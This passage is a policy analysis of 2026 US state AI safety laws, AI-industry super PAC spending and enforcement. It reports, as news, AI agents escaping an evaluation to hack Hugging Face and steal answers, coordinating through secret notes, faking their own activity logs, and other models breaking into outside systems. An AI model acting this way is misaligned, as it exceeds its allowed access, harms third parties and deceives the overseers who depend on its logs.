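The rival network, Public First, has a super PAC for each party and a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads its Democratic super PAC. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X also gave money, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The article notes that both networks accept some safety rules and agree on protecting children online. They differ most on whether federal law should override state laws.

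Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stipulated that its money can't be used on elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. Even with this condition, a gift that pays for a group's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigns.

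Citation Needed's figures from around July 2026 show how the networks had spent their money.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Spent on elections | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8 million | None |
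| Opposing Republicans | None | $98,000 |

Public First appears to have spent more than twice what it raised. The most likely reason is that super PACs report election spending within days but donations only periodically, so some donations weren't in the filings yet.

### Meta's money in state elections

Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Both support state candidates Meta considers friendly to technology. Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to a third committee, California Leads, which had more than $9.5 million left at the end of 2025.

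The $65 million shouldn't be added to CalMatters' $39 million. CalMatters' total already includes $20 million that Meta moved to a new California committee in 2025, and that $20 million is probably part of the $65 million too.

Meta's committees matter more to the groups behind the state bills than Leading the Future does, because state legislators write those bills. The groups have nothing comparable. Encode, for example, gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign in Utah.

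### The campaign against Alex Bores

Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Manhattan district in 2026. Leading the Future made him its main target. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary by mid-June. Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI.

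Spending for Bores soon overtook spending against him. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for Bores by then, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. In the end, according to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries that year.

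Leading the Future helped to defeat Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. But Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. He noted that the group hadn't celebrated the result. Calvin's explanation leaves out the $15 million that Public First spent promoting Bores, which alone could account for much of the rise. But Leading the Future's attacks probably helped attract that money, and they made an otherwise obscure state bill national news. Bores said the spending had "served to elevate the issue of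 AI".

On the same day, Fiefia won his race for the Utah Senate after months of publicly defying the White House over his AI bill. He had made the AI industry's election spending a campaign issue.

### The November elections

Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to close general election races.

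Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described the results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

That goes too far, because most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including Public First's own. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. Many of these Republicans would probably have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Wins in safe seats are equally poor evidence, since the candidates didn't need the help. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had nevertheless concluded by October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

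By late October, the groups sceptical of AI had also spent $9 million opposing Republicans and under $1 million opposing Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). This could cause trouble for the state bills' sponsors, who need Republican votes and have worked hard to appear nonpartisan. A Republican legislator may not distinguish between Encode and a super PAC that has just attacked a colleague.

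### Does industry money swamp the safety groups?

The tech industry outspends the groups behind the bills in state elections, where the groups have nothing comparable to Meta's $65 million. Meta and Google probably also outspend them on lobbying, though much of that lobbying had nothing to do with frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic did not outspend them on lobbying in California, and in the race for Bores's seat, the side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side.

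Public First's money adds little to the nonprofits' own budgets. It comes largely from Anthropic and people connected to it, so the contest in New York was partly between two groups of AI investors. Anthropic supports state safety laws now, but it has its own commercial interests and might not support the next bill, which would leave the sponsors to rely on their own budgets.

Money can also influence legislators without being spent. Catherine Bracy, the founder of TechEquity, told CalMatters that legislators see a company's "war chest" and worry about facing it in a future election. This effect would be hard to detect because it would consist mostly of bills that nobody introduced. But it didn't stop the Illinois House from passing SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in May 2026, a month before the New York primary, while Leading the Future was spending millions against Bores. OpenAI's support for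 SB 315 may have reassured some of those legislators.

### Does money buy less once voters care?

Sneha Revanur of Encode told Qureshi in May 2026 that she wasn't very worried about Leading the Future. She thinks political money works when it amplifies what the public already wants, or when "no one is paying attention". Her example is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose candidates won about 90% of their races in 2024. Few people choose a candidate based on cryptocurrency policy, so candidates could give Fairshake what it wanted with little risk of losing votes. Leading the Future copied Fairshake's methods and shares some of its people and donors, but Revanur argued that AI had become too important to voters for the same approach to work.

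The elections mostly fit her argument. Leading the Future avoided contested races, and opposing the AI industry didn't seem to hurt Lasher or Fiefia. Bores lost despite $15 million in support, which also fits her argument but is less flattering to her side. One primary and a Democratic wave are weak evidence, though. Fairshake's 90% success rate may also overstate the effect of its money, since a super PAC can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

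A bigger difficulty is that voters seem to have cared about data centres rather than frontier safety. They rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, and Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated how much people despise them. Someone angry about a data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on third-party audits. If so, by Revanur's own argument, frontier safety could still be the kind of issue on which money works well.

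This is especially likely for the details of a bill. Voters may notice whether a governor signs an AI safety law, but hardly anyone outside the negotiations will know whether it requires companies to report the theft of a model before or only after somebody is hurt. Companies did well on such details in both California and New York. Public opinion may therefore help the groups get a law passed, but they may still be outmatched when legislators and governors decide what goes into it.

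## What are the groups asking California for now?

In December 2026 Encode and the Secure AI Project began asking California for much more than disclosure. They are sponsoring AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would put evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let a state agency issue orders in an emergency. They are also sponsoring a Senate bill to limit how much computing power companies use to build AI that improves itself. Fourteen months earlier, they had settled for SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish documents and report accidents.

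### The incidents that supporters cite

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project defended SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators wrote stricter rules. A good deal of evidence emerged in the summer of 2026, but little of it seems to have come through SB 53.

In the best-known case, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor its testing properly. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Bonta said that experimental models had escaped OpenAI's control and broken into other systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of a model or a model reached outside networks. That description is broad, so some may have been minor.

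*The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), from the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argues that it's unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, and that most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary statements. The cuts of September 2025 are partly responsible, because they limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and a model can break into another company's computers without injuring anyone. AB 1 would undo much of that change.

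Legislators were also losing patience. Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that they questioned AI executives and outside experts at a committee hearing in October.

### Two audit laws that don't require audits

By then California had two new laws about auditing AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 9 September and referred to the "concerns raised in recent incidents", according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither law requires AI developers to hire an auditor, though StateScoop misleadingly calls them "new audit requirements".

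SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state credential outside bodies called independent verification organisations. According to McNerney's office, they need relevant expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The state must publish the selection criteria by 1 May 2027. Developers can then decide whether to use a credentialed organisation.

AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a register, starting in 2029, that anyone who audits AI must join, with standards for independence and reporting. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a 2025 version of the bill required auditors to keep clients' information confidential, with exceptions for subpoenas, official inquiries by regulators and peer review. Companies are unlikely to show outsiders their most valuable models without some promise of confidentiality, but auditors also have to be able to answer regulators'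 questions.

The two bills started separately. In June 2026 the legislators agreed to amend them to work together, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. At that stage SB 813 would have created a state commission to write voluntary safety standards. The final law doesn't seem to create one, and it leaves the work to the Government Operations Agency and working groups.

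The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 813 by 31 votes to 7. It approved the final version 39–0 on 30 August, and the Assembly voted for it 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The bill places no requirements on companies that don't volunteer, which probably made it easier to support.

### Should an audit protect a company in court?

SB 813 originally offered companies more. The attorney general would have accredited expert panels, and a company that chose to meet a panel's standards would have gained "some legal protections", according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *AI Bills Incoming*.

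There is a reasonable case for giving audited companies legal protection. Audits are expensive and may turn up something embarrassing, so few companies will ask for one unless they get something in return. But the protection also gives companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor, and gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. Someone hurt by a company's model could then lose a lawsuit because the company had passed such an audit.

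The final law has a much weaker link between audits and liability. A company sued over harm from its AI can cite its audit in court, but the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, in wording that Moses quotes. This seems a sensible compromise, although it may leave the credentialed auditors with few customers.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, still thought the state was offering too much. It warned in August that a state designation could by itself "convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public", and said California shouldn't award one unless it could guarantee rigorous qualifications. It wanted the state to rely on international standards instead.

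The nonprofit Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to a January analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. Encode and the Secure AI Project don't seem to have campaigned prominently for or against either audit law. Their other positions suggest they would have disliked SB 813's first version. The Secure AI Project had fought the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444. A week after Newsom signed SB 813, both groups told the US Senate that companies must not be able to opt out of independent evaluation, which SB 813 allows them to do.

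### The governor's order

On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It told state agencies to speed up work on the two audit laws and to prepare recommendations by 16 November on four further subjects, which Moses lists:

- mandatory independent verification;
- auditors embedded in AI companies;
- kill switches, meaning ways to shut a model down in an emergency;
- wider reporting of incidents.

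Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included outside audits and a shutdown requirement. His order asked officials for advice, which is not the same as supporting a bill, and he was about to leave office. Still, the order made it harder for opponents to call these ideas extreme. Moses, who posted around the deadline, was still waiting for the agencies to publish their recommendations.

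Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 three weeks after the deadline, and the bill addresses all four subjects. SB 53 followed advice that Newsom had asked for, and that approach worked. It may work less well this time because he won't be the governor who decides.

### The ASSURE Act

AB 1 would apply its strongest requirements to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Unlike SB 53's revenue test, this spending threshold could cover companies such as Safe Superintelligence that have nothing to sell yet. Washenko (2026) also reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would extend the state's rules further into model development.

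The table compares AB 1, as Bauer-Kahan's office summarises it, with the final version of SB 1047 and with SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | AB 1 (introduced 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most duties | Developers of models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier research |
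| Outside checks | Annual audit | None | Evaluators inside the company, assigned by the state |
| Before release | Tests, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published report on the model | Assessment of catastrophic risk, also required before internal use |
| Emergencies | Company must be able to shut down copies it controls | No shutdown requirement | State can issue emergency orders |
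| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected if they work in safety roles | Stronger protection than SB 53 |
| Public computing cluster | CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute | Not mentioned |

The embedded evaluators are the biggest change. Because they would work at the company, they could ask about a test the day it goes wrong rather than review it later in an annual audit. Federal examiners already work this way at the largest American banks. Under AB 1 the state would also assign the evaluators, whereas companies in Illinois choose their own auditors.

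Evaluators who spend years in the same company's offices may still come to see things as the company does. They will also be hard to find, because there were already too few qualified people for the annual audits once proposed in SB 53, and AB 1 needs people who can evaluate continuously. Johnson (2026) writes in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that legislators were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits in October.

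AB 1 would give the emergency power to the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports under SB 53. The office could order a company to contain an incident or disclose information about one. *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials could also order a company to stop training a model. Bauer-Kahan's summary doesn't mention training, but an order to "contain" an incident could presumably include stopping a training run that had caused it.

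On this point AB 1 goes well beyond SB 1047, which required companies to be able to shut their models down but left them in control of the shutdown. AB 1 may be milder in another respect, because SB 1047 banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, while Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 mentions risk assessments and "substantive requirements" but not a ban. If a company could release a model after finding a serious danger, the assessment would be much less useful. According to Moses, Encode has asked for minimum safety standards that the state enforces before release, so it will probably push for something firmer.

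Nathan Calvin of Encode suspected in 2024 that many opponents of SB 1047 were really worried about the laws that would follow it. AB 1 suggests that those opponents had a point, since California passed a law with light requirements and its sponsors returned the following year to seek much stricter ones. Supporters can fairly answer that the models also got more dangerous.

### The Senate bills

On the day Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, two senators announced bills about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The fear is that each generation could speed up work on the next until people can no longer check what they deploy.

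Encode, the Secure AI Project and Bonta are sponsoring Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that companies devote to self-improvement and make them wait before using a new model to train others. Becker said it would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but didn't name them.

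The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. It could also restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to reducing risk. Data Governance Signal reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. It's not yet clear whether a cap would apply from the start or only after those findings. The difference matters because an agency with few AI experts could take a long time to justify a limit that five very rich companies oppose.

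Compliance with the cap would also be hard to measure. A company might use the same model to fix bugs in its shopping assistant and to design its next training run, and someone would have to decide which use counts as self-improvement. The monthly reports may therefore be more useful than the cap, at least at first, because outsiders currently have to guess at most of these numbers.

Leonie Kessler, a policy director at the Secure AI Project, called the bill one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the research firm Guidelight AI Standards, appeared with Becker and Bonta to support it, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Some people worried about AI catastrophe think this kind of bill matters more than safety standards. One commenter on Moses's post,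 for example, expected standards to be only a minor obstacle and wanted to slow training itself.

McNerney went further than Becker and proposed a temporary moratorium on developing self-improving AI. His second bill would require outside evaluators set up under an earlier law, apparently SB 813, to continuously oversee AI development. If so, he is trying to make his voluntary system compulsory three months after Newsom signed it into law. The senators' package also covers safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

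Focal News names no sponsors for McNerney's bills. Encode and the Secure AI Project have backed a limit on AI self-improvement but apparently not a pause. They may disagree with a pause, or they may think a cap is more likely to pass. A proposed moratorium could even help them by making Becker's bill look moderate.

### How the industry may respond

The leading developers and their trade associations don't appear to have taken public positions on AB 1 or Becker's bill in the first two days. Moses expects AI companies to resist any government power to shut down their models, but thinks a well-written safety standard could win their support. Anthropic has warned that self-improving AI could lead to a loss of human control, so it will find it awkward to dismiss the problem. It could still easily object to a cap set by state officials.

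Trade groups will probably repeat their objection to audits in Illinois, that no agreed standards exist for judging frontier models. The objection is stronger against AB 1, because the consequences could include an emergency order as well as a critical report. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force would also be more tempted to challenge binding rules than it has been to challenge SB 53's disclosure rules.

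### The timing problem

The Legislature starts its main work on 4 January 2027, and most California laws take effect in the January after they pass. AB 1 would normally take effect in January 2028 at the earliest, about when Jurkovic thinks AI could far surpass human ability.

Moses lists four quicker routes: an urgency clause, a budget bill, an executive order and emergency powers. A bill with an urgency clause takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs two-thirds of each house. SB 53 got enough votes to qualify, but SB 1047 fell short in the Assembly. AB 1's requirements are closer to SB 1047's, and the sponsors might have to weaken the bill to win the extra votes.

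They also have to persuade a new governor, Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January. Moses hopes Becerra will sign a kill-switch law under an urgency clause. After the veto of SB 1047, the sponsors' most urgent task is probably to find out what the new governor will accept.

Even if AB 1 were signed quickly, evaluators wouldn't be available right away. California's criteria for verification organisations aren't due until May 2027, and its register of auditors doesn't open until 2029, a year after AB 1 would ordinarily take effect. Unless Newsom's order speeds up this schedule, the state could be assigning evaluators to AI companies before it has a list of people qualified to do the work.

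## Have the laws changed what AI companies do?

California's SB 53 has made some of the AI companies' voluntary promises legally binding, but there is little public evidence that it has changed how they build or test their models. Its requirements began to apply on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). It is too early to judge the other two state laws, because New York's RAISE Act starts a year after SB 53 and the Illinois rules on safety frameworks and audits start in 2028.

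### What the companies published

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's central requirement. It already had a voluntary safety policy, so the new document probably changed little inside the company. OpenAI relies on its Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53 and sets out how the company rates each model's danger and which extra safeguards the riskier ones need.

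According to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from California's Office of Emergency Services, the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice before the law, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

The required reports on new models changed even less. Developers already published "system cards", which describe a model's abilities and safety tests, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised that a card with the right information would satisfy the law. A careful company therefore had almost nothing new to write, though it could no longer quietly stop publishing this information. That may be SB 53's most valuable effect, but it is nearly impossible to tell whether companies would have cut back on safety without the law.

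It is unclear how many companies the law covers. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). She was too harsh about the frameworks, which anyone can read. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the law's computing threshold, so any safety reports it published on those models were voluntary.

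The year's best-known safety decision also went beyond what SB 53 requires. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave selected organisations early access so they could fix their software, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing. SB 53 doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, so Anthropic could probably have sold Mythos to anyone unless its own framework ruled that out.

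OpenAI is a better example of a framework affecting a company's behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that it paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. The law may have made OpenAI more careful about following its framework, but the company had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and had plenty of reason to pause anyway.

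### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first prominent accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, the small watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, objected to the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

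OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It argued that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous about this requirement and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and had to rely on indirect tests.

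Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously. Both critics had reason to resent OpenAI after the subpoenas, but anyone can check their argument against the published documents. One weakness in OpenAI's defence is that the company explained its ambiguous promise only when it released the model. A framework can't constrain a company much if the company can decide at release what the framework means.

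OpenAI might still win in court. SB 53 exempts misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, as the Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation that this exemption wouldn't excuse, but the attorney general would first have to prove what an ambiguous sentence required.

The accusation seems to have been public criticism rather than a formal complaint to the state. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would enforce the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and it has announced no penalty in the ten months since. Still, a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine under the law, whereas before 2026 it risked only embarrassment.

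### The attack OpenAI may not have had to report

The laws faced a harder test in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers. The Assembly's background paper cites 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board where they could leave one another secret notes, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

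Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack hadn't met SB 53's threshold for reporting. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by the lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026), explains why it might not have. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, has to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might count as deception, but they expected the risk condition to be the hardest to meet because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

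Their article came out in July, before outsiders knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the AI research group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks very much like deceiving the developer, so the case for mandatory reporting is now stronger than it was when Snow testified. Lawyers can still argue about whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but it is hard to think of a harmless incident that would meet that condition if a swarm of agents hacking another company without instructions does not.

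Legislators may not have realised that this argument could be made. Their background paper describes reportable incidents as those that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and it doesn't mention deception. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe incident reporting as a way to monitor AI after deployment, but in this case much of the danger came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

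The state might have learned very little even from a mandatory report. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a short summary. The public learned far more from METR and Redwood Research, another research group, but only because OpenAI let them investigate. It limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregular behaviour as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been good enough.

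New York's original reporting rule, which Governor Hochul later rewrote, might have covered an attack like this one because it applied even when nobody was hurt.

OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test logs, Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing. The company found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems after a testing partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped the tests and told the organisations. This is good evidence for the theory behind SB 53, that the industry and the government learn from disclosure, but it happened without the law.

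### How many reports has California received?

The public doesn't know whether any incidents have been reported. California's Office of Emergency Services has set up a secure website where developers and the public can report them. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow in August whether any reports had come in, he talked about the state's work with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't give a number. There may have been no reports, or he may have wanted to protect confidential information.

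Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a company may choose another reasonable schedule. These summaries could have been the state's best source on OpenAI's unreleased model. Snow told the hearing how they would help his office spot patterns of risk, but didn't say that any company had sent one. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a law like this requires companies to report on risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for doing them, companies have a reason to do them badly or skip them.

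No public evidence shows whether employees have used the new whistleblower channels. Under state law, incident reports, summaries of internal risks and reports from protected employees are exempt from public records requests, according to Counsel Stack. That secrecy is reasonable, since companies and employees would report less if competitors and managers could read everything. From 2027, SB 53 requires the state to publish anonymised annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports, so outsiders should soon be able to tell whether anyone is using the system.

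*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the protections before they took effect, so it can't settle how well they work. Some employees have been willing to speak publicly. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, Mission Local reported in September, and an Anthropic researcher resigned that month over safety. These protests don't show that employees tried the official channels and found them useless, because someone can think the industry is moving too fast without having a violation to report.

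### What the attorneys general did

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, hasn't announced any fine under SB 53. He opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI in November over how it had secured and monitored its testing. SB 53 doesn't set standards for testing, so he would have to rely on other laws unless OpenAI broke a promise in its framework or misled people about it. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story, reports that Bonta said in September he was watching whether AI companies complied with laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that doesn't include SB 53.

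States with no frontier law acted just as quickly. In August the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI, citing consumer protection and data privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama followed up with a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

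The 15 included Nebraska and Utah, where frontier bills backed by Encode and the Secure AI Project had failed that spring. Republican officials there were apparently willing to confront an AI company once something had gone wrong. This is politically encouraging for the groups, but it weakens the claim that a state needs a frontier law before it can respond to an AI company's failure. Still, SB 53's reporting rules are supposed to help officials learn about a danger beforehand, which is harder than investigating an attack that has already made the news.

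### Have the states built regulators?

Sneha Revanur's main argument for the first laws is that they build up state regulators who could do more later. The prediction is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it so far, and none of the three states appears to have published how many people work on its frontier law.

California gave most of the work to a cybersecurity centre that the Office of Emergency Services already ran. By August, seven months after the law took effect, the centre had built the reporting website and briefed frontier developers on their duties. But it gave those briefings after the summer's incidents, and it was still writing its procedures for responding to a serious report.

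The state's budget totals don't show how much is for AI. The governor proposed $3 billion and 1,914 positions for the Office of Emergency Services in 2026–27, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Most of that money is for grants and disaster funding. The Department of Justice, which Bonta runs, would have 6,093 positions for all its work, from firearms checks to consumer protection.

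Bonta has also announced an AI oversight programme with its own investigators and lawyers, according to a blog post by Ho (2026), *California Just Built an AI Enforcement Unit*. He announced it while investigating sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, so SB 53 may have had little to do with it.

New York has the best chance of proving Revanur right, because its new AI office can write rules and developers pay the office's costs. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, has built expertise in a new technology before. Its acting head told legislators that the department had tripled the staff of its cryptocurrency team in the four years she oversaw the team, and had collected more than $200 million through enforcement (Asrow, 2026, *Statement by DFS Acting Superintendent Kaitlin Asrow*). If the AI office grew in the same way, it would have far more influence than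 the text of the RAISE Act suggests. But its work doesn't begin until January 2027, and it may have to compete for specialists with a separate online safety office that Governor Hochul proposed this year.

Illinois gave the job to its existing emergency management agency. Arnold and Llerena worry that some of the state laws restrict what officials may do with companies' internal risk assessments. They write that a warning about national security would be much less useful if it stayed "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

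### Does SB 53 require too little?

Some of the law's supporters now say that SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed, would have done more. Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Calvin said it would have allowed the state to start setting up mandatory audits, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have put state policy about two years ahead. These are guesses, since the bill never took effect, and companies might have fought it in court. But an auditor might well have asked OpenAI why it kept testing after it noticed irregular behaviour in May.

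Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) reached a similar view before the law's effects could be studied. It scored the text of SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale, found only partial or vague agreement, and called the law "foundational but limited". The scores depend on the principles chosen, and they show what the law leaves out but not how companies have responded.

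In defense of SB 53, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. Newsom's office said the law's design allows updates as threats change.

The fullest defence is a Carnegie Endowment study from November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen writers, led by Scott Singer, wrote it to guide officials who have to carry out such laws. Its summary gives advice and does not measure compliance. *Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 "a critical first step" because it lets companies design their own safety practices while producing evidence for later laws. The study also says California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. It treats basic matters, such as which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should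 be, as decisions the state still has to get right.

Two of the study's writers have ties to its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which at least suggests that the office is hiring people who know the field.

Producing evidence is a good aim for a first law, but SB 53 has to be judged by how well it does that. The most informative AI incident of the year became public because two companies chose to talk about it. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that their accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

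### Does it burden companies for little benefit?

The members of Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 called the bill's concerns hypothetical. Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna still thinks regulation should come from the federal government. That description of the concerns is much harder to defend after the summer of 2026, but critics can fairly point out that nobody died and that no event has yet reached the scale SB 53 defines as catastrophic.

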